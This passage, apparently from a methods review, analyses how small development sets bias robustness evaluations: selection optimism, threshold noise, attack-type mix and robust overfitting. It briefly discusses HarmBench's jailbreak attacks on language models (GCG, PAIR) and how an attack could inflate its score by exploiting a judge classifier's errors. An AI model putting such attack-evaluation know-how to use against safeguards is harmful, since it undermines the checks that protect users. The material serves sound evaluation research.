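| Configurations compared | mₖ | Optimism with 100 examples | Optimism with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 5.1 |

If a team compares 20 variants of a defence on 100 examples, and every variant truly withstands 50% of attacks, the team should expect the best one to score about 59%. Attackers likewise overestimate an attack's success rate if they try 20 settings on the same requests and report the best result. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of configurations, and going from 20 to 1,000 less than doubles it. It shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, as the width of a confidence interval does.

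Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper gives an example with three alternatives whose estimated values have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The winner is the alternative with the highest estimate. If all three are equally good, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average, according to a table that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is 0.54 too high on average and the best alternative wins 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the estimate is 0.07 too high and the best alternative wins 98% of the time. If three defences have true accuracies near 50% and five percentage points apart, they are one standard deviation apart in a test on 100 examples and about three apart in a test on 1,000.

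### When some configurations are better

Developers tune because they expect configurations to differ in true score. Suppose the true scores of k configurations are draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A development score is the true score plus an independent error, so development scores have variance τ² + σ², and the highest of the k is on average mₖ√(τ² + σ²) above μ.

Only part of this lead is real. Real differences account for a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the variance in development scores, and for normal variables the same share of any configuration's lead over the average is real, in expectation. Multiplying the winner's lead by this share, and by the remainder, gives

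expected true gain = mₖτ²/√(τ² + σ²)

selection optimism = mₖσ²/√(τ² + σ²).

With perfect information, the developer would always pick the configuration with the highest true score and gain mₖτ. The expected selection loss is mₖτ minus the actual gain.

For example, take ten configurations near 50% accuracy whose true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. With m₁₀ = 1.54, the results in percentage points are:

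| Development examples | Winner's apparent lead over the average | True gain | Selection optimism | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

With 100 development examples, nearly three quarters of the winner's apparent lead is luck. Choosing the winner still beats picking a configuration at random by 2.4 points, which is about half of the improvement available. Increasing the set to 400 examples adds another 1.2 points of true performance, and going from 400 to 1,000 adds only about 0.5. If a paper reports the development score, a small development set therefore distorts that score much more than it harms the method's true performance.

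Selection loss also has a maximum in this model, 0.30mₖσ, which it reaches when τ is about 0.8σ. The loss is smaller when the configurations barely differ, because choosing the wrong one matters little, and when they differ greatly, because noise rarely prevents the developer from choosing the best one. For ten configurations and 100 examples, the maximum is 2.3 points, close to the example's loss of 2.2. Trying more configurations raises the maximum. Doubling the number to 20 increases the example's loss to 2.7 points, but the true gain also rises, from 2.4 to 2.9, because the larger pool is likely to contain a better configuration.

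### Scoring every configuration on the same examples

The calculations so far assume that the errors in the configurations' scores are independent, as they would be if each configuration had its own development examples. In practice, developers test every configuration on the same examples, so, as in a paired comparison, part of the error is shared and doesn't affect the ranking.

If the errors of any two configurations have correlation r, each error consists of a shared part with variance rσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)σ². Only the individual part can make the wrong configuration win, so the formulas for gain, optimism and loss hold with σ√(1 − r) in place of σ. At r = 0.5, the optimism for 20 equally good configurations on 100 examples falls from 9.3 to 6.6 points. For the ten unequal configurations, the true gain rises from 2.4 to 3.0 points, optimism falls from 6.6 to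 4.1, and selection loss falls from 2.2 to 1.6. The shared error averages zero across development sets but is present in any one of them, and subtracting the expected optimism does not remove it. The winner's score therefore remains as uncertain as an ordinary score from 100 examples.

The correlation r depends on how often configurations succeed and fail on the same examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For classifiers of similar accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the optimism for equally good configurations by a little over a third. Variants of a single defence probably agree more than these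 classifiers, some of which had quite different designs. But these figures come from unaltered images. An attack run separately on each configuration changes the images differently each time and often starts from a random point, which could lower the agreement.

Successive checkpoints from one training run are an extreme case, because they often give the same answer on nearly every example. If two checkpoints with 50% accuracy agree on 95% of examples, r is 0.9 and the individual error is only about a third of the full error. But their true scores also tend to be close, so noise can still determine which checkpoint scores higher. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, 2017) warns that random error from a small validation set can mislead developers about when to stop training. A larger validation set, however, leaves fewer examples for training.

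### A guarantee for many configurations

The normal model gives averages, and it assumes a particular spread of true scores. Hoeffding's inequality makes neither assumption. For one configuration fixed in advance and n independent examples, it states that

P(|score − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any of k configurations has an error of ε or more is therefore at most 2k exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

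ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration's score, including the winner's, is less than ε from its true accuracy. For 20 configurations and δ = 0.05, ε is 18.3 points with 100 examples and 5.8 points with 1,000. These bounds are much larger than the expected optimism of 9.3 and 3.0 points because they must cover errors in both directions, for any accuracies and any pattern of correlation, and must hold 95% of the time.

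The guarantee also limits selection loss. If every development score is within ε of the true score, selection loss is at most 2ε. The winner's development score is at least as high as that of the truly best configuration, but the winner's can be up to ε too high and the best configuration's up to ε too low. With 20 configurations and 100 examples, this limit is nearly 37 points, which is of little practical use. The formula is more useful for showing how error grows with the number of configurations, k. Because k appears inside a logarithm, going from 20 to 1,000 configurations on 100 examples raises ε only from 18.3 to 23.0 points.

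The guarantee is much more useful on a large set. Mania and colleagues calculated a sharper version for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using exact probabilities for models with 75.6% accuracy. If a team chose 257,397 such models in advance, it would have a 95% chance of measuring every model's accuracy to within a percentage point. Taking the models' similarity into account improved the guarantee by a factor of four.

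### When each choice depends on earlier scores

The logarithm applies only if the list of configurations was complete before anyone saw a score. Developers usually look at the results, change the leading configuration and score it again, so the later candidates depend on the particular examples in the set.

A valid guarantee then has to cover every configuration the developer could have produced if the scores had been different. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, from 0 to n correct answers, so a developer who follows fixed rules and has seen k − 1 scores could have arrived at any of (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ configurations. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to k, so the error bound grows roughly like √(k/n) instead of √((log k)/n). Mania and colleagues note that a simple strategy, similar to combining selected models, can produce a bias of this size.

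Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a developer has 100 development examples and 100 classifiers that answer by tossing a coin. If the developer picks the best classifier, it will score about 62% or 63% on those examples. If the developer instead reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50%, the classifiers will agree with the development labels about 54% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 100 will then get about 79% of the development examples right, but still only half of new examples.

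Ordinary adaptive tuning can be much less harmful than this artificial example. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) compared random search, which ignores earlier scores, with two Bayesian optimisers, which use them to decide what to try next. The Bayesian optimisers were slightly more likely to finish with a worse configuration than one they had earlier ranked first, but the loss in performance was smaller when this happened. The final choice of one of them, HEBO, was significantly closer in performance to the best configuration it had tried than random search's was to its own best. The other optimiser did not differ significantly from random search. Bayesian optimisers may do less harm because they fit a smooth curve through all the scores, which averages out some of the noise.

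### Setting a detector's threshold

Some defences are detectors that give each input a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A developer might set the threshold to block 1% of harmless inputs and then report what share of attacks the detector catches. If the development set has 100 harmless inputs, a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. The threshold must then lie between the two highest harmless scores, so it depends on only one or two of the 100 inputs.

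Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the second-highest score. The true false alarm rate is above q only if at most one of the 100 inputs belongs to the highest-scoring fraction q of all harmless inputs. The probability of this is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ + 100q(1 − q)⁹⁹.

A detector meant to block 1% of harmless inputs may block one of the 100 in a development set. If the threshold is therefore set at the second-highest score, the true false alarm rate will be between 0.24% and 5.4% for 95% of development sets. The average is 2/101, or 2.0%, twice the intended rate. A threshold just below the highest score would lower the average to 1.0%, but it would still depend on a single example. With 1,000 harmless inputs, the detector may block ten, and a threshold at the eleventh-highest score gives a true rate between about 0.55% and 1.8% for 95% of development sets.

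An error in the threshold also changes the share of attacks the detector catches. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs and attacks follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector catches half of all attacks when its true false alarm rate is 1%. It would catch 31% at a false alarm rate of 0.24% and 76% at 5.4%. Two equally good detectors, each with a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, could therefore easily appear very different. Adding more attacks to the development set wouldn't help, because only harmless inputs determine the threshold.

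### Experiments outside adversarial robustness

The best-known experiments on small validation sets used ordinary data with no attacker. They are relevant to robustness benchmarks because the mechanism is the same for any noisy score, but the effects may differ in size.

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, studied methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers often trained these methods with 1,000 labelled images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but tuned them on about 7,000 other labelled images. Anyone who had 8,000 labels would use most of them for training. Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples in the worst case. The semi-supervised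 methods had SVHN error rates of 5.35% to 7.62%. For error rates in that range, the usual normal approximation gives only about 2,000 to 2,700 examples, which is still at least twice the number of labelled training images.

Oliver and colleagues measured the noise directly by training a model with each method and scoring it on ten random, non-overlapping validation sets of each size. They could tell some methods apart with 1,000 validation images, but not with 100, a more realistic number for a training set of 1,000. At an error rate of 5.35%, the standard error on 100 images is about 2.2 points, as large as the whole range between the semi-supervised methods. Because all models were scored on the same images, they also compared each model with one reference method. The variation was still larger than the differences between the models, and they concluded that model selection with such small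 sets may not be feasible.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Overlapping error bars show that the choice will often be wrong, but it can still be better than a random one, as the example with ten configurations showed. The experiment didn't measure how much accuracy a developer would lose. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, suggested a test that would have measured this: tuning on the smaller validation set and reporting the resulting test performance. *DMT* (2020), a later semi-supervised method, did use a validation set of only 200 images instead of the customary 5,000. To distinguish similar settings, its developers replaced each correct answer's score of 1 with the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. This finer scale also favours more confident models.

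Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used artificial data so that they could calculate the true error of every model. They trained a classifier on a fixed set of 256 examples with many combinations of two hyperparameters, and chose the best combination on each of 100 random validation sets of 64 examples. The validation error of any fixed combination was right on average, but the validation error of the winning combination was "strongly biased" towards zero. The choice was usually good, but some validation sets led to models that were far too simple and others to models that fitted the noise in the training data. With validation sets of 256 examples, the true errors of the chosen models varied less and there were fewer bad choices.

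Cawley and Talbot then tuned classifiers on 13 standard benchmark data sets, some real and some artificial, using leave-one-out cross-validation. This trains on all examples but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats for every example. They compared a classifier that uses one adjustable scale for all input features with a more flexible version that has a separate scale for each. The flexible version is equivalent to the simpler one when all its scales are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a set of heart disease data with 170 training examples and 13 features, its cross-validation error was lower (37.0 against 42.6, as a sum of squared errors), but its test error rate was 22.81%, compared with 16.73% for the simpler version. This six-point difference is far more than the ten-configuration example would suggest. In that example, each new configuration is a fresh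 draw from the same pool, so trying more of them raises the expected true performance. An optimiser adjusting 14 hyperparameters on 170 examples can instead keep finding settings that suit only those examples. In another of their experiments, on artificial sets of 64 examples, the cross-validation error fell throughout tuning while the true error began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps.

Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias in two common ways of reporting results. The first tunes once on all the data and then estimates the error by cross-validation with those settings, so every test example has already influenced the tuning. This made the error rate on a breast cancer data set look 1.2 points lower than when they repeated the tuning without the test examples. The second tunes on the first five of 100 random splits and uses the median settings for all 100. It lowered the reported error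 on the heart data by 1.0 point, while three competing classifiers differed by only 0.14 points under a fair procedure. Not all of that 1.0-point reduction is bias from tuning on test examples, because the median of five settings is often a better choice than any one of them. Cawley and Talbot found that the advantage persisted on artificial data with no overlap between tuning and test examples.

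Schneider and colleagues provide evidence on a much larger scale by reanalysing tuning results from seven earlier studies. Their main measure, overtuning, compares the test performance of the final choice with that of the best configuration that led at any point during the search. They excluded the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, while in about 10% the final choice did worse on the test data than the first configuration tried.

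One of the seven studies varied the amount of data, with a smallest setting of 400 training examples and 100 validation examples. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 runs from that study, each comparing 500 random configurations. For accuracy in the smallest setting, the estimated gap between validation and test error was about 3 points for Elastic Net, a simple linear method, and 5 points for CatBoost, a more flexible tree-based method. The best of the 500 configurations would have been 1.1 points better than the one chosen for Elastic Net and 1.8 points better for CatBoost. These differences are probably slight overestimates, because the researchers identified the best configuration by its score on 5,000 test examples, and the highest of 500 noisy scores is too high.

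If 500 configurations all had a true accuracy of 50% and made independent errors, the best score on 100 validation examples would overstate accuracy by about 15 points. The measured gaps are much smaller, partly because every configuration was scored on the same validation examples and partly because the researchers retrained the chosen configuration on all the data before testing it. With ten times as much data, the gap shrank by an average of 0.026 across the study's three performance measures, and the selection loss by 0.010 (2.6 points and 1.0 point on an accuracy scale). Some of the improvement may have come from the training set, which was also ten times as large.

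## What can a small development set fail to represent?

The formulas for sampling error and selection optimism assume that development and test examples are drawn from one pool and face the same attack. This is often untrue in robustness benchmarks. A development set may have only a few examples of some attack types, or a different mix of types from the test set, and developers may tune against fewer or weaker attacks than the final evaluation uses. More examples would fix sparse coverage and chance differences in the mix, but would not help a developer who never runs the attack that breaks the defence.

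### Few examples of each attack type

The 9:1 split that Wang and colleagues used for AdvGLUE leaves only about six AdvSQuAD questions for development. It also leaves only about a tenth of the items that AdvGLUE takes from ANLI, CheckList and StressTest. StressTest's items are generated by rules, and AdvGLUE uses the ones about numbers.

| Source | Test items | Implied development items | Effect of one answer on the test subscore | Effect of one answer on the development subscore |
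|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSQuAD | 57 | 6 | 1.8 points | 17 points |
| ANLI | 193 | 21 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| StressTest | 194 | 22 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| CheckList | 303 | 34 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

RoBERTa trained with FreeLB answered 37 of the 57 AdvSQuAD test questions correctly, and DeBERTa answered 31. If these were the models' true success rates and their errors were independent, the FreeLB model would tie with or score below DeBERTa on about 47% of six-question sets, so a developer would learn almost nothing from comparing the two on the development questions.

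The overall score can also hide a complete failure on a rare type of example. The six AdvSQuAD questions belong to the QNLI task, which has 148 development examples according to *Add adv_qnli data files*, a change record on Hugging Face, which hosts the data. A model that got all six wrong would lose only about 4 points on the task.

### A different mix of examples

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Adversarial GLUE* lists 148 development examples for the sentiment task SST-2 and 81 for RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text follows from another. RTE makes up 21% of the development examples across SST-2, QNLI and RTE, but 11% of the test examples. If each development set were a ninth the size of its test set, SST-2 would have 158 development examples, QNLI 108 and RTE 34.

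This difference can change which model looks better. Suppose a team pools the three tasks and measures overall accuracy. The table weights the test accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for two models, first by the task proportions of the test set and then by those of the development set.

| | ELECTRA | RoBERTa with SMART |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 58.6% | 50.9% |
| QNLI | 57.5% | 52.2% |
| RTE | 23.0% | 70.4% |
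| Pooled, test mix | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Pooled, development mix | 50.5% | 55.6% |

ELECTRA is slightly ahead with the test set's mix of tasks and five points behind with the development set's mix. A development set ten times as large with the same mix would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. AdvGLUE's official score avoids this problem by giving each task equal weight.

Within a task, however, every example counts equally, so the mix of attack types affects the score. RoBERTa trained with SMART scored 58–65% on the five types of word-level attack, compared with 51–53% for RoBERTa trained with FreeLB. FreeLB led by 66.9% to 39.3% on CheckList items and by 64.9% to 31.6% on AdvSQuAD. Which model scores higher on a development set can therefore depend on its proportions of word-level attacks and of CheckList and AdvSQuAD items.

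If the mix of attack types in the test set is known, developers can correct for it by scoring each type separately and weighting the subscores by the test proportions. The AdvGLUE website has offered a development set that names the attack behind each example since March 2023, and an annotated test set since January 2024. The second release makes the proportions easy to check, but the test set is no longer secret. Another drawback of reweighting is that it gives more influence to types with very few examples. If AdvSQuAD's six questions in the QNLI development set were weighted by AdvSQuAD's 5.9% share of the test set, one answer would move the task score by 1 point instead of 0.7.

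Chance can also unbalance the mix of attack strengths in a small development set. In the NIPS 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues divided the images into batches of 100 and randomly chose a limit on the pixel changes for each batch: 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. The 1,000 development images made only ten batches. If all four limits were equally likely, a development round had a 22% chance of leaving out at least one of them. For the 50 batches of the final round, that chance was about two in a million. Either using more images or assigning each limit to a fixed share of the batches solves this problem.

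### HarmBench's held-out behaviours and second classifier

Mazeika and colleagues controlled the mix of behaviours in HarmBench by sampling within each combination of topic and behaviour type, then adjusting the numbers by hand. The validation set has 40 standard behaviours and 20 each of three other types: requests for copyrighted text, requests with a supporting text, and requests with an image. The test set has 160, 80, 80 and 90 of these types, respectively, so the proportions nearly match. However, the validation counts are still too small to estimate success rates precisely for each type. If an attack succeeds on 10 of the 20 behaviours with a supporting text, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 30% to 70%.

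The development and test sets deliberately contain different behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues want to measure automated attacks, and they argue that an attack is no longer automated if researchers adjust its settings by hand for each behaviour. Testing on unfamiliar behaviours shows whether an attack works without these adjustments.

HarmBench also has two classifiers that decide whether a model's answer exhibits the harmful behaviour. Some attacks, such as PAIR, use a classifier while searching for a prompt. If the final evaluation used the same classifier, an attack could raise its score by eliciting answers that the classifier wrongly labels as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues therefore provide a validation classifier for development and reserve another for the test. They built the test classifier from Llama 2 13B Chat and the validation classifier from a different model, Mistral 7B,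 using half of the fine-tuning data.

On about 600 human-labelled answers, the validation classifier made 51 errors and the test classifier made 41. They shared 26 of these errors, whereas independent errors would have overlapped on only three or four answers. (The paper also reports that the validation classifier agreed with people 88.6% of the time, which would mean about 68 errors, not 51.) Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are distinct enough to keep the test valid, but the test classifier was wrong on half of the answers that the validation classifier misjudged. Both classifiers learned from GPT-4's labels, which may explain some of the overlap. Using a second classifier for the test thus reduces the benefit of exploiting the validation classifier's errors but doesn't remove it.

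The validation and test classifiers also disagreed on 40 of about 600 answers, with only the validation classifier wrong on 25 and only the test classifier wrong on 15. An attack's measured success rate on the same answers could therefore differ by up to 6.7 percentage points between the two classifiers, although disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out. Adding validation behaviours would give a more precise estimate of the attack's success rate under the validation classifier, but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate under the test classifier.

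### Average and worst-case scores

Kurakin and colleagues ranked the defences in the 2017 competition by average accuracy over all valid attacks. They also calculated each defence's lowest accuracy against any single attack.

| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5% | 26.7% |
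| erko | 4 | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |

The winning defence had one of the lower worst-case scores in the table, and the defence with the highest worst-case score finished 24th. With 5,000 images, sampling error is at most about 1.4 points either way, so it can't explain a gap of 42 points. Attacks showed a similar reversal. TSAIL's non-targeted attack had the highest average success rate, 78.2%, but succeeded only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best. The second-placed attack averaged 77.7% and had a success rate of at least 34.1% against every defence.

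An average over many attacks can hide a very poor result against one of them. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defence ranking, so each had a weight of 0.7%. If TSAIL had done as well against its worst attack as against the others, its average would have risen only from 95.3% to 95.9%. The average also included targeted attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as much weaker than non-targeted ones.

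Average accuracy is a reasonable guide if attackers choose at random among the submitted programs, but the worst case matters more if they can try several and keep the one that works. Even the worst-case accuracy of 53.6% may overestimate robustness, because an attacker who could choose a different program for each image might cause errors on more images than any single program did.

### Tuning against too few attacks

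A developer who tunes against a few attacks may never test against the most damaging one. Five attacks drawn at random from the 145 would have a 3.4% chance of including it. Even if the ten most damaging attacks were about equally damaging, five random draws would miss all of them 70% of the time. Running the five attacks on more images would not change these odds.

Developers rarely choose attacks at random, and familiar attacks tend to be similar. To train a network to remove adversarial noise, the TSAIL team distorted 20,000 ImageNet images with two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. They ran the attacks against many models, which varied the noise, but both attacks compute the noise from the model's gradient. A defence can learn to remove this kind of noise and still be vulnerable to another kind.

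The ranking of language models by robustness can change with the attacks used to test them. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to refuse harmful requests, using prompts that the attack GCG kept updating during training. GCG then had a success rate of 5.9% against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 models. Over a larger set of attacks, however, the average success rate was lower against both Llama 2 models than against the fine-tuned model. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite its prompts. A developer who tested the models only with GCG would therefore have chosen a different one than if they had run the full set.

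Adding attacks can bias the results if the developer chooses by the worst score, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If a defence truly withstands each of 20 attacks on 50% of images, and the errors in the scores are independent, its lowest score on 100 images will average about 41%. A larger development set reduces this bias because it makes every score less noisy.

### Holding out attacks

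A benchmark can reserve both examples and attacks for the final evaluation. Kurakin and colleagues argue that a researcher can't establish a defence's strength with attacks prepared in advance, because a new attack may work in a way the researcher did not anticipate. In their competition, the attacks were written by independent teams with an incentive to break the defences. The final round tested defences on secret images and against these teams' programs. However, it did not reserve whole types of attack, and several teams could submit variations on the same gradient method.

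A stricter split would assign each attack type entirely to either development or testing. For example, a designer could use AdvGLUE's word-level attacks for development and keep the human-written items for testing. The test score would measure whether a defence generalises to unfamiliar attacks, and a drop from the development score would reflect the change of attack as well as any selection optimism. The test would have two sample sizes, the number of examples and the number of attack types. Thousands of examples from three attack types would give a precise result for those types but little evidence about others.

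### Cheap attacks in development, stronger ones in the final test

Developers have to run an attack again for every configuration they compare, so they often tune with one that takes little compute and save a stronger one for the final score. The stronger attack can change the ranking, and so the choice of configuration, because it lowers some defences' scores much more than others.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, a defence that gives an image classifier a "dummy" class for each real one. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the model produces 20 scores. Training steers adversarial images of a cat, for example, towards "dummy cat", which the model converts back to "cat", the right answer, at test time. An ordinary attack lowers the score for "cat" until another class overtakes it. That class is usually "dummy cat", so the model still answers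 "cat".

In symbols, let z₁ to z₂₀ be the scores, with y for the true class and y + 10 for its dummy. An ordinary attack aims for

z_y < max z_i over all i ≠ y,

but the model gives a wrong answer only if

max(z_y, z_{y+10}) < max z_i over the other 18 classes.

Yu and colleagues designed an attack that lowers both the real and the dummy score. They tested one such defence with several attacks:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
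|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 60.64% |
| AutoAttack | 56.80% |
| DAWA, 100 iterations | 35.60% |
| DAWA, 1,000 iterations, with targeted attacks added | 26.42% |

Suppose a developer compares the dummy-class defence with another whose true robustness is 45% and which scores 45% under every attack in the table. The dummy-class defence would score more than ten points higher under projected gradient descent or AutoAttack, but nearly 19 points lower under the longer version of DAWA.

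Yu and colleagues count 4,900 iterations for AutoAttack, the standard test on RobustBench. DAWA did much better with 100, so its advantage came from its objective, not its computing budget. These figures come from DAWA's developers, but they are hard to dismiss because each altered image that stays within the allowed limit and fools the model proves a failure.

A small set would have been enough to reveal the problem. If the longer version of DAWA broke every image that AutoAttack broke, then on 100 images the 30-point gap between them would have a 95% interval of only about ±9 points.

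### Variation between training runs

Language researchers often tune on an ordinary development set and then report results on a harder "challenge" set. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tested this practice by training each of several language models ten times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of BERT's accuracy between runs was 0.24 points on MNLI's standard development set, 1.51 points on HANS, a set of template-based sentences, and 3.76 points on StressTest's numerical items, where the best and worst runs were about 10 points apart. AdvGLUE takes its StressTest items from this numerical set.

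Runs that score almost the same on standard data can therefore differ greatly on tests of a particular weakness. Zhou and colleagues also compared checkpoints within each run. The checkpoints' rankings on different standard sets had correlations above 0.95, but their correlation with rankings on the numerical test was low. A checkpoint's MNLI score is thus a poor predictor of how well it handles numbers compared with other checkpoints.

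The researchers then split each challenge set into 80% for development and 20% for testing. Choosing checkpoints on the matching development part instead of MNLI raised average test accuracy from 41.1% to 48.2% on the numerical items and from 61.6% to 64.3% on HANS, but barely changed it on some other sets. Using relevant development examples can thus raise true performance by several points. The gain may be smaller for new kinds of questions, because both parts of a challenge set came from the same collection.

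Better selection did not reliably make the results more stable. The standard deviation fell from 3.49 to 2.64 points on the numerical items, but on another part of StressTest it rose from 0.88 to 2.70. To explain the instability, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy between runs into two parts. If Cᵢ is 1 when a run gets example i right and 0 otherwise, then for N examples

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

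The first sum measures how much individual answers vary between runs, and the second measures how much they vary together. On the numerical items, the square roots of the two parts were 0.33 and 3.74 points, so joint changes accounted for about 99% of the variance. Answers to items made with the same rule tend to be right or wrong together, and a new training run can change many of them at once.

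Four times as many items of the same kind would shrink only the first part, lowering the standard deviation from 3.76 to about 3.74 points. Training four models and averaging their scores would halve the standard deviation to 1.88. A developer comparing two training methods therefore needs more runs, because single runs of two equally good methods could differ by 10 points. A larger set of relevant examples does help a developer choose the best trained model to use, because the differences between runs are then real differences in quality.

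## What happened when robust models were selected on small validation sets or on the test set?

When a developer trains an image classifier to withstand attacks, its accuracy under attack usually peaks partway through training and then drops by several points, so the last checkpoint is weaker than the one at the peak. Finding the peak takes labelled images that the model hasn't trained on. Some teams have set aside about 1,000 training images for this, and others have used the test set.

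### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples. For each batch of images, an attack searches for the allowed change that increases the model's loss the most, the loss being a measure of how wrong the answer is. The optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. In symbols, training looks for

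min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ in Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in this way for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). They approximated the inner maximum with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150.

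Shortly after the first cut, a large network called a Wide ResNet reached a robust test error of 43.2%. The error then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on all four datasets they tried:

| Dataset | Lowest robust test error | Error at the end of training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
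| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The lowest errors are a little too low because the researchers chose them using the test images. But if all 200 checkpoints of the CIFAR-10 model had been equally good, with independent errors in their scores, the best would have looked only about 1.4 points better than it was, which is too little to explain a rise of 8.2 points.

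Measuring accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal the problem. On CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, between the checkpoint that performed best under attack and the end of training. A developer who compared the two checkpoints on unaltered images, even a very large number of them, would have chosen the final one, which is much worse under attack.

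### Choosing a checkpoint with 1,000 held-out images

Rice and colleagues then held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used them to choose which checkpoint to keep. For this experiment they trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18. The checkpoint they chose had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to 20 of the 10,000 test images.

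Even this difference probably overstates the error added by selecting on a small validation set, because the 46.7% is the lowest of many test errors and is therefore biased low. The difference is also too small to show that one checkpoint is better. If exactly one of the two checkpoints were correct on 5% of the test images, the standard error of the difference would be 0.22 points.

Validation on 1,000 images should be enough for the main task, which is to avoid the far worse late checkpoints, even though each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 48.0% at a checkpoint chosen on validation images to 42.5% at the end of training. If two such checkpoints give different results on a fifth of images, the standard error of their difference on 1,000 images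 is 1.4 points, and the 5.5-point drop is nearly four times that. With 100 images, the standard error would be 4.4 points, and the worse checkpoint would score higher about 11% of the time.

Near the peak, neighbouring checkpoints are usually so alike that choosing the wrong one costs little.

The drop from 48.0% to 42.5% also shows that a low-compute attack can be good enough for choosing a checkpoint. The researchers chose theirs with ten steps of projected gradient descent but measured both accuracies with the much stronger AutoAttack. Robustness had fallen so far by the end of training that the chosen checkpoint didn't have to be the exact peak under AutoAttack.

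But neighbouring checkpoints aren't always alike. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by a classifier, the robust test error kept varying by almost 10 points even after the training error had settled. It averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, while the best checkpoint had 40.2%. Choosing a good checkpoint can therefore lower the error by several points. If the checkpoints' true error rates have a standard deviation of 4.3 points and the noise in their validation scores is independent, the normal model used earlier for tuning implies that selecting on 1,000 images would achieve about 94% of the available improvement, and selecting on 100 images about 65%.

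### Larger hold-out sets

Images set aside for validation can't be used for training, so a larger validation set can make the model worse. The 2023 trajectory paper includes an experiment on this, though its method uses the held-out images for more than choosing a checkpoint. From epoch 100 onwards, the method regularly divides the last 1,600 updates to the model into four stretches of 400. It then scales the change from each stretch by a multiplier between 0 and 1, with a separate multiplier for each of the six blocks of a ResNet-18. The method sets these 24 multipliers to make the model as robust as possible on the held-out images.

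| Held-out images | Images left for training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
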